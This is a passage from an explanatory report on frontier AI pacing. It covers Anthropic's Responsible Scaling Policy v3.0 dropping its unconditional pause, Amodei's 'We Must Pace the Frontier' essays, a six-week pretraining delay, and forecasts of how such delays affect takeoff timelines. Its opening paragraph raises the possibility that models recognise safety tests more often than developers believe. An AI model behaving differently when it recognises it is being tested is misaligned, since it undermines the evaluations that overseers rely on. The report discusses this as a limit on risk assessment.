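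Hidden abilities remain a possible exception to the precursor condition. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic said the limitations of its analysis included the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. METR's horizon measurements cannot rule out either possibility.

### A promise that depends on competitors

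Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the general promise to pause, but the company dropped it in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on what every developer does, and that if careful companies paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. METR had raised the same worry in 2023. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

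The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong protections, which Anthropic must then match. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a competitor that lacks strong protections, though Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

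GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged it better to be honest about these constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The change affects what happens after tests catch a warning sign, because a company with too little time to prepare can get more only by slowing down. It doesn't affect whether warning signs appear or whether tests catch them.

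### Six weeks and fourteen days

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive made that argument for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He was concerned that progress had become too fast, but did not say that it had become discontinuous.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but announced that Anthropic had begun to slow down. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would also wait fourteen days, as an experiment, before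 using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

Anthropic held back training because its protections were not good enough, which is the closest it has publicly come to the pause it described in 2023. But Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard, not as the result of a test. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably speak up about a pretence of that size. A third pointed to other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

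The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modelled takeoff in detail, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research would continue in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thought its model somewhat underestimated the effect. It estimated that the fourteen-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei had suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expected to postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

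These results come from a model and are very uncertain, but METR's horizons suggest the same difficulty. Suppose a developer notices the danger when models can handle eight-hour tasks, and immediately starts work on security that takes two years to build. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will handle tasks of about 800 hours, or five months of full-time work, by the time the security is ready. The developer could have tested every model along the way without finding a discontinuity. At that rate, a 90-day wait is shorter than one doubling.
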